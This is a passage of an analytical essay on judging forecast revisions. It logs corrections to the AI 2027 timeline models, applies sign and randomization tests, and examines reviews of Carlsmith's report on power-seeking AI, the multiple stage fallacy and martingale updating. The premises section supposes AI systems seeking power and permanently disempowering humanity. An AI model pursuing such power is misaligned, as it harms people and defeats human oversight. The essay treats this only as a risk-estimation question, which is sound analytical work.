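Most of the proposals the authors rejected would also have made the date later. titotal wanted much less weight on accelerating growth, and objected that the authors had assumed a maximum RE-Bench score instead of estimating it from the data. When the maximum was estimated, it was far below the best humans' scores and AI had almost reached it, so the superhuman coder would never arrive. The authors replied that reference solutions to the same tasks scored about twice as high as the estimated maximum. This was a good reason to reject the proposal, and the log should record that reason, since an auditor may want to know whether the authors examined proposals for earlier dates as closely.

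At least one of titotal's objections points to an earlier date. For one of its gaps, the second model assumed that the time horizon would double every three months, but by that stage its own runs with accelerating growth had the doubling time down to 1.2 months. Making the two consistent would shorten the gap and bring the date forward slightly. The modelers conceded that the objection might be right, then dropped the whole component from their next model.

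Some corrections didn't affect the forecast. The AI 2027 website had a graph of rising time horizons that readers took for the model's output, and Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander compared new AI systems with it in public. titotal established that no version of the model had produced the curve. Much later, the authors found a bug in it that made the curve too high in 2025. They apologized, but pointed out that a typical run of the real model gave a lower curve, so the same new results would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates. This correction belongs in the log with a size of zero, because someone who counts all the errors critics found might otherwise assume that each had made the forecast too early.

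### The weight on accelerating growth

The clearest change in the other direction came when the authors were answering criticism that 45% was too much weight for accelerating growth, and decided it had been too little. In AXRP's *50*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland explained that the original figure was a compromise. Acceleration had seemed likely, but there was little evidence for it and other people disagreed, so Lifland gave it the same weight as constant growth. In the later model, Lifland's weight on acceleration is about 90%.

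The change was based on an argument rather than new data. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and a trend can reach infinity in a finite time only if it accelerates. titotal had already rejected the idea that horizons should become infinite. The revision also weakened the acceleration slightly. In the median case, each doubling is 8% easier than the last instead of 10%, which in the old model would lengthen the 37 months to about 42. The log therefore needs one entry for the change in weight, which makes the date earlier, and another for the change in the acceleration's strength, which makes it later.

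The old model's results show roughly how much the weight matters. With every parameter at its median, the superhuman coder arrived in September 2028 under constant growth and in January 2027 under accelerating growth, so switching a run from constant to accelerating growth moves its date 20 months earlier. The difference can be larger in the new model. The AI Futures Project reported that when Kokotajlo tried constant growth there in December 2025, full coding automation was delayed by five years, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time as well, it came in 2030. Kokotajlo doubted that the other parameters should stay fixed in such a test, because someone who expects constant growth would probably also choose a different required horizon.

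### The December 2025 model

In December 2025 the group replaced both of its timeline models with a single new one. With median parameters, the superhuman coder now arrived in December 2031, about five years later than in the old model with accelerating growth. The AI Futures Project divided the difference among four causes:

- new parameter values, about one year, of which 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted
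- less help from AI before it automates coding fully, about two years
- slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff, about one year
- counting the computing power that experiments need, about one year

The interpolation bug accounts for part of the two years in the second item. The old model also ignored diminishing returns, the tendency for further software gains to get harder to find, and assumed larger speed-ups along the way than the new model produces. The bug explains half of the difference in speed-ups, and the modelers attributed the other half to their choice of an optimistic formula.

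Adding the December figures to the earlier ones would count the earlier corrections twice. The five-year shift is measured from the original April 2025 model, before any corrections. By the time the replacement came out, corrections had already moved Lifland's median 27 months later, which is nearly half of the five-year shift.

The choice of starting point also hides the change that made the date earlier. The original comparison starts from the accelerating version of the old model, because the new model also accelerates, and all four causes make the date later. If the comparison starts from the constant-growth version instead, the total shift is only 3.25 years, and there is a fifth cause, the switch to accelerating growth, which makes the date 20 months earlier. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first makes the revision look entirely one-directional.

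The new model's takeoff was slower as well, mostly because the group now used AI's past progress on various tests to estimate how quickly AI improves at research judgement. The new model also lets computing power grow during takeoff, which makes takeoff faster. In early January the group corrected an error in its published comparison of the two models, and the correction made the new model's dates slightly later and its takeoff slightly slower.

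### The updates of 2026

The April 2026 patches all made the date earlier, but they were not independent. The AI Futures Project gave METR's new measurements as the main reason for shortening the doubling time to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. An auditor could reasonably record the new data and the shorter doubling time as one entry, leaving only Kokotajlo's lower required horizon as a separate entry. The group published the patches' combined effect only as a change in the authors' personal medians, which also reflected evidence from outside the model, such as Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

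The August 2026 update was more mixed. The AI Futures Project added two new ways to estimate when AI will replace a company's coders, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Simulating training runs made takeoff slower, but raising two parameters for research judgement made it faster. Lifland raised them after seeing early results from an outside evaluation. The rate at which AI's judgement improves went from 2.1 to 2.3, and the advantage of a top researcher over a typical one went from 3.7 to 4.

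The same update removed an approximation that had become false. The old code set the current speed of AI research to what it would be with no help from AI. Since AI was already helping, the model's estimate of how much progress lay behind each recent gain in ability was too low, and so was its estimate of how long the remaining gains would take. Correcting this makes the forecast date later. But the update included the correction among various minor code changes and made the timelines slightly shorter overall, so a reader who followed only the headline dates would have missed it.

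The AI Futures Project also clarified what it was forecasting. Its supplementary material had implied that the dates allowed for delays with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, although some of the authors had assumed no such delays. The group now forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible. This is a change to the question rather than a patch to the model, but it is worth noting beside the log. An author who had allowed for such delays would now give earlier dates without having learned anything new about AI.

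### Reading the log

The table below lists the main entries up to August 2026. Directions refer to the arrival date unless the row mentions takeoff, and sizes appear only where the source gives them or they can be derived from its figures.

| When | Patch | Kind | Proposer and trigger | Direction and size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Model the supply of researchers and past research | Equation | Authors, after feedback | Later | Accepted |
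| May 2025 | Start accelerating growth later, but in more runs | Equation | Authors, after feedback | Mixed | Accepted |
| 2025 | Fix the interpolation of speed-ups | Bug | Critic, running the model backwards | Later, 9 months | Accepted |
| 2025 | Put less weight on accelerating growth | Parameter | Critic, doubting the arguments for it | Later | Rejected |
| 2025 | Estimate the RE-Bench maximum from the data | Parameter | Critic, refitting the curve | Later, possibly never | Rejected |
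| 2025 | Shorten a gap in the second model | Parameter | Critic, checking consistency | Earlier, slightly | Overtaken |
| Dec 2025 | Raise the weight on accelerating growth from 45% to 90% | Parameter | Authors, answering a critic | Earlier, up to 20 months in the old model | Accepted |
| Dec 2025 | Update other parameters | Parameter and data | Authors, rebuilding the model | Later, 1 year | Accepted |
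| Dec 2025 | Reduce AI's help before full coding automation | Equation and bug | Authors, rebuilding the model | Later, 2 years | Accepted |
| Dec 2025 | Slow the growth of computing power and staff | Parameter | Authors, rebuilding the model | Later, 1 year | Accepted |
| Dec 2025 | Count the computing power for experiments | Equation | Authors, rebuilding the model | Later, 1 year | Accepted |
| Dec 2025 | Estimate research judgement from past progress | Equation | Authors, rebuilding the model | Slower takeoff | Accepted |
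| Jan 2026 | Correct the comparison with the old model | Bug | Authors | Later, slightly | Accepted |
| Apr 2026 | Add new METR measurements | Data | Authors, regular update | Earlier | Accepted |
| Apr 2026 | Shorten the doubling time | Parameter | Authors, new measurements | Earlier | Accepted |
| Apr 2026 | Lower the required horizon from three years to one | Parameter | Kokotajlo, impressed by a new AI model | Earlier | Accepted |
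| Aug 2026 | Add estimates from programmers' speed-up and revenue | Equation | Authors, weaknesses of time horizons | Not separated | Accepted |
| Aug 2026 | Simulate training runs | Equation | Authors | Slower takeoff | Accepted |
| Aug 2026 | Raise two research-judgement parameters | Parameter | Lifland, outside evaluation | Faster takeoff | Accepted |
| Aug 2026 | Stop assuming that AI gives no help today | Equation | Authors | Later | Accepted |

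Of the accepted patches with a clear effect on the date, eight made it later and four made it earlier. Seven of the first eight, up to January 2026, made it later, but three of the four since then made it earlier. Counting only through January would therefore show strongly one-directional revision toward later dates, while counting only April would show every patch making the date earlier.

The kind of patch matters as much as its date. Every bug fix and new equation with a clear effect made the arrival date later, while new measurements made it later in December 2025 and earlier in April 2026. The log therefore doesn't show the authors consistently defending an early date or consistently retreating from one. It suggests that the original equations gave too early a date, or that people mainly searched them for errors that would have that effect.

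The people who examined AI 2027's equations in 2025 mostly had a reason to look for errors that made the arrival date too early. titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but began reading the code because the scenario kept spreading and people were basing life decisions on it. titotal's essay also dismisses the possibility of an intelligence explosion through software alone. To titotal's credit, the essay offers no rival date. It draws six curves through roughly the same data, with arrival dates from 2026 to never, and endorses none of them.

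The bounties were open to anyone, but a scenario famous for its early date attracts readers who think the date is too early. The authors had a reason to resist patches towards later dates, because they had reputations to defend. They accepted many anyway, and found the largest ones themselves while rebuilding the model. Kokotajlo has also examined forecasts with later dates than the group's. In one, by a forecaster at OpenAI, Kokotajlo objected to the estimate that running advanced AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computation than running GPT-4. Lowering that estimate would make the forecast earlier. Critics on both sides seem to have found the kind of error they would have expected.

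The authors and critics interpreted the same corrections differently. The authors considered a two-year shift normal for such a young field, and stressed that the corrected model still gave a 30% chance by the end of 2027. They compared it with Davidson's takeoff model, where correcting some key parameters moved the median from about 2040 to about 2030. In July 2025, Lifland cited corrections to the model as one reason for moving a personal forecast later, as the AI Futures Project recounted in January. When the dates moved earlier again in April, the AI Futures Project reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions.

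In titotal's view, fixing individual errors didn't address the main problem. METR had only 11 data points, and two curves fitted them about equally well, but one gave a horizon of a few months by 2030 and the other an infinite one. Adding equations to such a model lets its authors add more guesses, so titotal thought the more elaborate May version could easily be worse. Johnson similarly complained that the two sources of acceleration largely determined the headline date, so correcting other parameters could make little difference. The log can't settle this dispute, because a model may have balanced corrections and still rest on too little evidence.

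An auditor should next look at the list of unchecked parameters. In a footnote, titotal mentions that the original code slows progress after 2029, but chooses not to discuss it. That assumption makes the forecast later, and it received far less attention than the assumptions that make it earlier. titotal also felt unqualified to judge the second model's estimated gaps, which add up to about two years, and mostly left them unexamined. The newer model has unchecked parameters too. One of its developers noted in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update that nobody had revised the projections of computing power and staff since December, and that AI spending now looked likely to be higher than they had expected then. Updating those projections would probably make the forecast earlier.

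## Testing whether the directions are too uniform to be chance

In the sign test, the auditor ignores the size of each change, counts how many went each way, and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven. The log of AI 2027's timeline models contains eight accepted patches that made the date later and four that made it earlier. Twelve tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 39% of the time, so chance could easily have produced the imbalance.

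If each change is equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, the probability that all k changes go the same way is 2 × (1/2)^k. This is a two-sided p-value because it counts both all-up and all-down outcomes. It is 0.25 for three changes, 0.125 for four, 0.06 for five and 0.03 for six. If the changes are mixed, the auditor adds the probabilities of the observed split and every more uneven split, again in both directions.

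An auditor who tested the AI 2027 log in January 2026 would have found that seven of eight patches moved the date later, with a p-value of 0.07. With the next four patches included, the p-value rises to 0.39. Because the result depends so much on when the counting stops, the auditor should choose the period before looking at the directions.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is a good place to try the test, because a dozen people reviewed the same few numbers. Carlsmith wrote it in 2021 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. It has six premises, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier ones are true:

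1. Timelines (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
2. Incentives (80%): there are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
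4. High-impact failures (65%): some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment (40%): this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): the loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises, and treated the result as tentative. Low and high values for the premises gave results from 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations were salient that day.

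### Twelve reviews

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, including those by Kokotajlo and Lifland, who later worked on AI 2027. An academic economist wrote another review but declined to make it public.

In the table below, ↑ marks an estimate higher than Carlsmith's, ↓ a lower one and = an unchanged one. All estimates are percentages. The p-value excludes unchanged and missing estimates.

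| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Higher / lower | p | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | | | 5 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 ↑ | 90 ↑ | 75 ↑ | 90 ↑ | 95 ↑ | 98 ↑ | 6 / 0 | 0.03 | 65 |
| Soares | 85 ↑ | 100 ↑ | 90 ↑ | 95 ↑ | 95 ↑ | 100 ↑ | 6 / 0 | 0.03 | over 77 |
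| Lifland | 65 = | 90 ↑ | 75 ↑ | 90 ↑ | 80 ↑ | 95 = | 4 / 0 | 0.125 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 ↑ | 65 ↓ | 65 ↑ | 80 ↑ | 50 ↑ | 90 ↓ | 4 / 2 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 = | 50 ↓ | 70 ↑ | 63 ↓ | 64 ↑ | 98 ↑ | 3 / 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 ↑ | 50 ↓ | 80 ↑ | 10 ↓ | 90 ↑ | 70 ↓ | 3 / 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Wallace | 10 ↓ | 80 = | 30 ↓ | 95 ↑ | 75 ↑ | none | 2 / 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tarsney | 55 ↓ | 80 = | 50 ↑ | 40 ↓ | 50 ↑ | 80 ↓ | 2 / 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
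| Anonymous 2 | over 99 ↑ | 50 ↓ | none | over 80 ↑ | under 1 ↓ | under 0.1 ↓ | 2 / 3 | 1 | under 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 ↑ | 20 ↓ | 0.1 ↓ | 30 ↓ | 0.5 ↓ | 98 ↑ | 2 / 4 | 0.69 | 0.00002 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 ↓ | 80 = | 40 = | 65 = | 20 ↓ | 50 ↓ | 0 / 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 ↓ | 80 = | 15 ↓ | 50 ↓ | 30 ↓ | 75 ↓ | 0 / 5 | 0.06 | 0.4 |

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly answered a version of the argument with three premises. The six figures in the table are quick guesses from Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

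Kokotajlo and Soares raised every premise, and Garfinkel lowered every premise he changed. A reader who judged each row of the table separately, using the usual threshold of 0.05, would suspect Kokotajlo and Soares of one-directional revision and come close to suspecting Garfinkel.

Yet the panel as a whole leans neither way. Seven reviewers put overall risk lower than Carlsmith did and five put it higher. Twelve tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 77% of the time. Four of the twelve reviewers gave a figure between 1% and 10%, the range over which Carlsmith's own estimate varies with his mood. Of the other eight, four were above that range and four below.

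The review also left little room for the usual kind of selective scrutiny. Critics of AI 2027 could choose which parts of the model to examine, but Carlsmith's reviewers were asked for a number on every premise. They could think harder about some premises than others, but they could not skip the ones whose errors suited them. The runs appeared anyway, so something other than this kind of selection can produce them.

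### Why the small p-values mislead

A unanimous run may appear by chance because there are many reviewers. If twelve people each chose the direction of six changes by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one of them would move all six numbers the same way is 1 − (31/32)^12, or 32%. Someone who picks out the most lopsided row and then tests it is using the same data to choose the hypothesis and to test it. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. Kokotajlo's p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03, becomes 12/32, or 0.375.

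This explains one run, but the table has several. Two reviewers raised all six premises. Even with twelve complete sets of answers, coin-tossing would produce that only about 5% of the time. Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Lifland also each moved every premise they changed in a single direction. Given how many numbers each reviewer changed, coin-tossing would produce an average of 0.9 reviewers whose changes all went one way. The panel has five, and the chance of five or more is below one in a thousand.

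So the direction of the reviewers' changes was not random, but that doesn't make the reviewers biased. The sign test assumes that each change is independent, and one person's opinions about six related premises are not. Lifland argued that the report gave too little weight to the number of separate actors who might deploy a dangerous system. Anyone persuaded by that argument would raise the probabilities of the premises about alignment, high-impact failures and disempowerment together. If that argument accounts for all three increases, Lifland made two independent changes instead of four, and the p-value rises from 0.125 to 0.5.

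A reviewer's general outlook can make a unanimous run much more likely. Suppose each change is the sum of two equally variable parts, a general outlook that affects all six premises and a separate judgment about the premise in question. Any two changes then have a correlation of 0.5. All six changes are positive only if every separate judgment exceeds minus the outlook. This requires minus the outlook to be the smallest of seven random draws from the same distribution, which happens one time in seven. Six negative changes are equally likely, so the chance of a unanimous run is 2/7, or 29%, compared with 1/32, or 3%, for independent changes.

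The chance that all k of a reviewer's changes go in the same direction is 2/(k + 1), which is a third for Garfinkel's five changes and two fifths for Lifland's four. Across the whole panel, this model predicts about four unanimous reviewers, close to the five observed. However, nobody measured the correlation, and 0.5 is only a convenient value.

Carlsmith suggested some shared causes when replying to Soares. A fast takeoff or a generally incompetent civilization would make several of the later premises more likely at once. Carlsmith saw less connection between how hard alignment is and how soon the technology arrives, except that someone who trusts a pessimistic school of thought will probably accept its views on both.

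An auditor can reduce the problem by counting the reasons for the changes instead of the changed numbers. Aschenbrenner changed only three premises but gave a largely separate argument for each: powerful AI would take longer to arrive, people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily if progress was gradual, and the values of uncorrected systems might be only subtly wrong. Three separate arguments for lower risk are still weak evidence of a pattern (p = 0.25), but this count is not inflated by counting one reason several times.

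### Weighting changes by size

Across the whole table, reviewers raised 34 estimates and lowered 27. Most reviewers still estimated a lower overall risk than Carlsmith did, because some of the reductions were very large. The first anonymous reviewer raised the probabilities of three premises and lowered those of three others, but cut the probability of high-impact failures from 65% to 10%, which brought the overall risk estimate to 2%.

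A randomization test accounts for the size of each change. Because the model multiplies its estimates together, the auditor measures each change as the logarithm of the ratio of the new estimate to the old one, then adds up the six results. The auditor then keeps the sizes fixed, tries all 64 combinations of signs, and counts how many give a total at least as far from zero as the actual one.

Thorstad raised two premises and lowered four, for which the sign test gives a p-value of 0.69. That test ignores the size of the changes. The increases were small, from 65% to 75% and from 95% to 98%, while the four reductions were large and included a 400-fold cut to alignment difficulty and an 80-fold cut to disempowerment. Reversing the two increases barely affects the total change, so a test based on that total depends mainly on the four reductions having the same direction. Eight of the 64 possible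 combinations of directions give a total at least as extreme as the real one, which lowers the p-value to 0.125.

Weighting changes by size doesn't alter the p-value when all of a reviewer's changes have the same sign, because only reversing every sign would give an equally extreme result. Kokotajlo's p-value therefore stays at 0.03. The test also assumes that a change of a given size could have gone either way, which is false for high probabilities. For example, Carlsmith's 95% can rise by a factor of only 1.05 but can fall by any factor.

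### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also funded a second review, through a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment. The reviewers were 21 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform where other superforecasters joined in. Carlsmith reported the final medians, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

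| Premise | Carlsmith (%) | Superforecasters (%) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65 | 80 | Higher |
| Incentives | 80 | 90 | Higher |
| Alignment difficulty | 40 | 58 | Higher |
| High-impact failures | 65 | 25 | Lower |
| Disempowerment | 40 | 5 | Lower |
| Catastrophe | 95 | 40 | Lower |
| Overall risk | 5 | 1 | Lower |

The superforecasters' medians are higher than Carlsmith's on three premises and lower on three, so the sign test shows no lean in either direction, even though their overall estimate is a fifth of his. The product of their first three medians is twice Carlsmith's product for the same premises, and the product of their last three is about a fiftieth of his.

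The gap remains without the last premise, which Carlsmith considered more a matter of ethics than of forecasting. The medians for the other premises imply a 0.5% chance that humanity loses power, while Carlsmith's numbers imply 5.4%. The main disagreement, which the count of signs doesn't show, is about whether people would stop a dangerous system in time.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers. He compared himself to the specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who kept disagreeing with superforecasters after long argument. But he accepted that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, so their lower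 numbers had to make him less confident.

### Does multiplying premises lower the answer?

Kokotajlo and Soares, the two reviewers who raised the probability of every premise, both objected to the method as well as the numbers. If breaking an argument into stages leads people to underestimate the probability of each stage, then a good reviewer should raise all six.

The objection takes its name from *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

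Yudkowsky describes three ways in which multiplying the probabilities of successive stages goes wrong. People forget that the outcome can happen without every stage. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so adding stages can make anything look unlikely, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more. The third error, which is the hardest to avoid, is underestimating the later stages. Someone estimating a late stage should imagine that all the earlier ones have already happened, but most people don't change their minds enough when they only imagine being surprised. Underestimating the probability of each of six stages by a tenth almost halves the product.

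Soares applied this to Carlsmith's estimate. If a cautious person gives each of n stages about even odds, the answer will be near 1 in 2^n whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two. Soares also tried it on himself, and got 77% with three premises and 69% from quick guesses for six.

Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. In an appendix to the report, he reduces the argument to three premises (65%, 35% and 20%), and the product is still about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and deliberately kept the versions consistent. He also restates the argument as a case for survival. Soares thought this made no difference, because survival still required only one premise to fail, so moderate probabilities would still favor it. Soares wanted an argument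 in which survival had several requirements, such as 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these had probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity would have a 22.5% chance of survival.

In his replies, Carlsmith argued that some claims do have many parts, and that multiplying is the right way to see, for example, how unlikely someone is to win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack. He thought that the last three premises are part of nearly any story in which AI causes a catastrophe, and that scenarios in which the other premises fail probably don't account for more than half of the risk. He also doubted that survival required all three of Soares's conditions. But he agreed that imagined surprises should change later estimates a great deal, and was considering a higher figure for disempowerment for that reason.

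The reviewers' own numbers offer some evidence that direct estimates of overall risk can be much higher than the product of the premises. Kokotajlo's six premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Most of the superforecasters gave an overall figure close to their product, but one whose premises multiply to 0.4% gave 15%, and another whose premises multiply to 0.007% gave 5%. These gaps don't show which figure is more accurate, and forecasters with good records do multiply stages. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, an earlier forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there did so all the time.

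The sign test assumes that a correction is equally likely to go up or down, and the dispute undermines that assumption. If the method pulls every premise towards the middle, low numbers should tend to rise and high ones to fall, so equal odds are the wrong comparison even for a reviewer with no bias.

### Carlsmith's own revision

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5% to above 10%, in the opposite direction from most of the panel. The panel's split also depends on the date of the count, because two reviews with estimates above the original 5% were added to the published set later, Lifland's in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. Without them, the split is seven lower to three higher.

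The note announcing the change doesn't break it down by premise, and the result of a sign test would depend on that breakdown. The product would rise to just above 10% if disempowerment alone went from 40% to 82%, or if each of the first five premises rose by about 15% of its value. A sign test would give a p-value of 1 for the single change and 0.06 for five upward changes out of five, although the final estimate rises by about the same amount in both cases. An auditor therefore needs a rule for what counts as one entry before counting anything.

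Some of Carlsmith's later worry came from his intuitions catching up with his stated beliefs, not from any correction. In a 2023 essay, he described being alarmed by the newest language models even though he had expected them to improve fast. He was still worried when he left for Anthropic in late 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he described himself as much more worried about the risk of misaligned AI than he thought the median person there was.

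### What a sign test can establish

A balanced result from a small model is very weak evidence against bias. With six changes, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if all six go in the same direction. With five, it can't fall below 0.05, so no pattern in Garfinkel's changes could have reached the threshold. If a biased reviewer has an 80% chance of raising the risk with each change, six independent changes will all agree only 26% of the time, so the test will fail to detect the bias about three times in four. Detecting that bias 80% of the time takes about 20 independent changes. If the chance of raising the risk is 70%, it takes roughly 50.

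The AI 2027 log is in between, with twelve accepted patches that clearly moved the date. At least ten of them would have to move it in the same direction for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level. If each patch had an 80% chance of moving the date later, that would happen only slightly more than half the time, and less often if some patches had a common cause. The split was eight to four, so the test neither shows a bias nor rules one out.

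The test works better on estimates from different people than on one person's estimates for several premises. When the 21 superforecasters were still working alone, 15 put the overall risk below Carlsmith's 5%, three put it above, two matched it exactly, and one gave an answer too ambiguous to count. Eighteen fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 15 to three less than 1% of the time. Because the superforecasters had not yet seen each other's answers, this is much better evidence of a common direction than Kokotajlo's six numbers, although they may share habits of thought, such as a preference for historical base rates.

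The test shows that superforecasters as a group gave lower estimates than Carlsmith. They may have been correcting an estimate that was too high, or they may underrate dangers that have no precedent, and either would produce the same 15 to 3 split. Carlsmith pointed out that his friends and colleagues were heavily selected for being worried about AI. A panel drawn from them could therefore have produced an equally small p-value in the other direction.

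## Judging a forecast that keeps moving the same way

A forecaster who lowers the same probability ten times in a row may be rational, even though the revisions would fail the sign test with a p-value of 0.002. Suppose a large earthquake has a 20% chance of happening in the next ten years, and the risk is the same each year until it happens. There is about a 98% chance that the first year passes without the earthquake, in which case only nine years of risk remain and the forecast should fall to 18.2%. Otherwise the earthquake happens and the forecast jumps to 100%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is 20%, the same as the original forecast.

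The forecast falls to 10.6% after five years without an earthquake, and to zero after ten. There is an 80% chance of no earthquake in those ten years, so four out of five such forecasts will be revised down ten times and never up.

### What rationality requires

A rational forecaster expects their next probability to equal, on average, the one they give today. Someone who says 20% today but expects to say 25% on average next month already has a reason to say 25%. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. In symbols, p(t) = E[p(t+1)], where p(t) is today's probability and E is the average over everything the forecaster might learn before the next forecast.

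The rule restricts the average revision, not how often revisions go up or down. In the earthquake example, a likely small fall balances an unlikely large rise.

A rational forecaster's mean arrival date is a martingale, but the median need not be, so it matters which one the forecaster publishes. Suppose an AI milestone has a 10% chance of arriving each year. The mean arrival is in year 10 and the median in year 7. If the first year passes without it, the mean moves to 11 and the median to 8. If it arrives in the first year, both become 1. The expected new mean is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10, so the mean has no drift. The expected new median is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3, so a rational forecaster should expect the median to move about four months later.

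Medians can drift earlier too. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 45% chance that the milestone arrives in 2030 and a 55% chance that it arrives in 2060, and will find out next year which is right. The median is now 2060. Next year it will be either 2030 or 2060, so its expected value is mid-2046, although it is more likely than not to stay at 2060.

Forecasters rarely publish a mean arrival date, because a small chance that the milestone comes centuries late makes the mean much later, and any chance that it never comes makes the mean infinite. The probability of arrival by a fixed year avoids both problems and is always a martingale, so an auditor should use that probability wherever the forecaster gives it.

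### The dispute over predictable updating

Yudkowsky, who objected to multiplying premises, also treats predictable drift as a sign of poor updating. In a Facebook post, he wrote that a slightly better Bayesian (someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability) spends years watching other people creep towards a view the Bayesian reached long before. He wrote that a sane person's own beliefs would follow a random walk. He wondered whether Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, would do better if it predicted what its own forecast would be in three years.

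The researcher Gregory Lewis answered that a random walk is the wrong standard. Skew is common even on questions without a deadline. In his example, a forecaster in early 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Good news would raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news would lower it to 54%. These average 60% only if good news is twice as likely as bad, so the forecaster should expect the next revision to be upward, and will often revise upward several times in a row.

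Lewis also warned forecasters against treating the crowd's movement towards their view as proof of foresight. Suppose the crowd rightly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and an overconfident forecaster gives each 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on all nine the crowd eventually moves towards the overconfident forecaster. Yet that forecaster's average squared error, known as the Brier score, is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090.

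Carlsmith accepted the mathematics of skew but worried about a mistake that skew doesn't justify. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6 in his 2023 example, will be frighteningly capable. They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% after seeing such a model, and at 10% after seeing a less capable one. Their probability today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they say 10% because distant AI doesn't feel alarming, their estimate leaves out an increase they already expect.

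Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake. His original 5% estimate, combined with a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by 2070, implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did exist. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened when he faced such a system than an 8% risk would justify.

He also pointed out that the martingale property limits how likely a forecaster can think they are to become much more worried. A probability can't fall below zero, so a forecaster at 5% can give at most an even chance of ever reaching 10%. If the chance were higher, the average future forecast would exceed 5%. More generally, the chance that a probability ever grows by a factor of x is at most 1/x. Thorstad, the most sceptical of the named reviewers of Carlsmith's report, estimated the risk at 0.00002%, so he could give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence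 that would justify 0.2%.

Within these limits, some people should expect their worry to grow. Carlsmith takes an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so one mile ahead. They will probably not see the sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely but that catastrophe isn't may be in a similar position. They can expect their estimate to rise from, say, 8% to 10%, but if it jumps to 50%, either they have learned something surprising or their earlier estimate was wrong.

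Carlsmith's advice depends on the later judgement being the better one. Someone with a phobia of flying can foresee that a crash will seem likely once they are on board, but has no reason to adopt that estimate beforehand. Carlsmith usually trusts his future judgement more because he will have more evidence by then. He also didn't want anyone to keep an old number just to be consistent. Under the martingale limit, he should have given at most an even chance of ever doubling his 5% estimate, but he more than doubled it soon after publishing. He allowed that new evidence might have justified the change, but thought he might simply have been wrong.

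They disagree about how often real drift comes from sluggishness and how often from skew, not about the mathematics. A commenter on Lewis's essay guessed that the drift on Metaculus was twice as likely if its users updated sluggishly as if they updated correctly, and admitted that the number was made up. On that guess, a reader who started at even odds would become 67% confident that the forecasters were sluggish, so the drift would be some evidence of sluggishness but far from proof.

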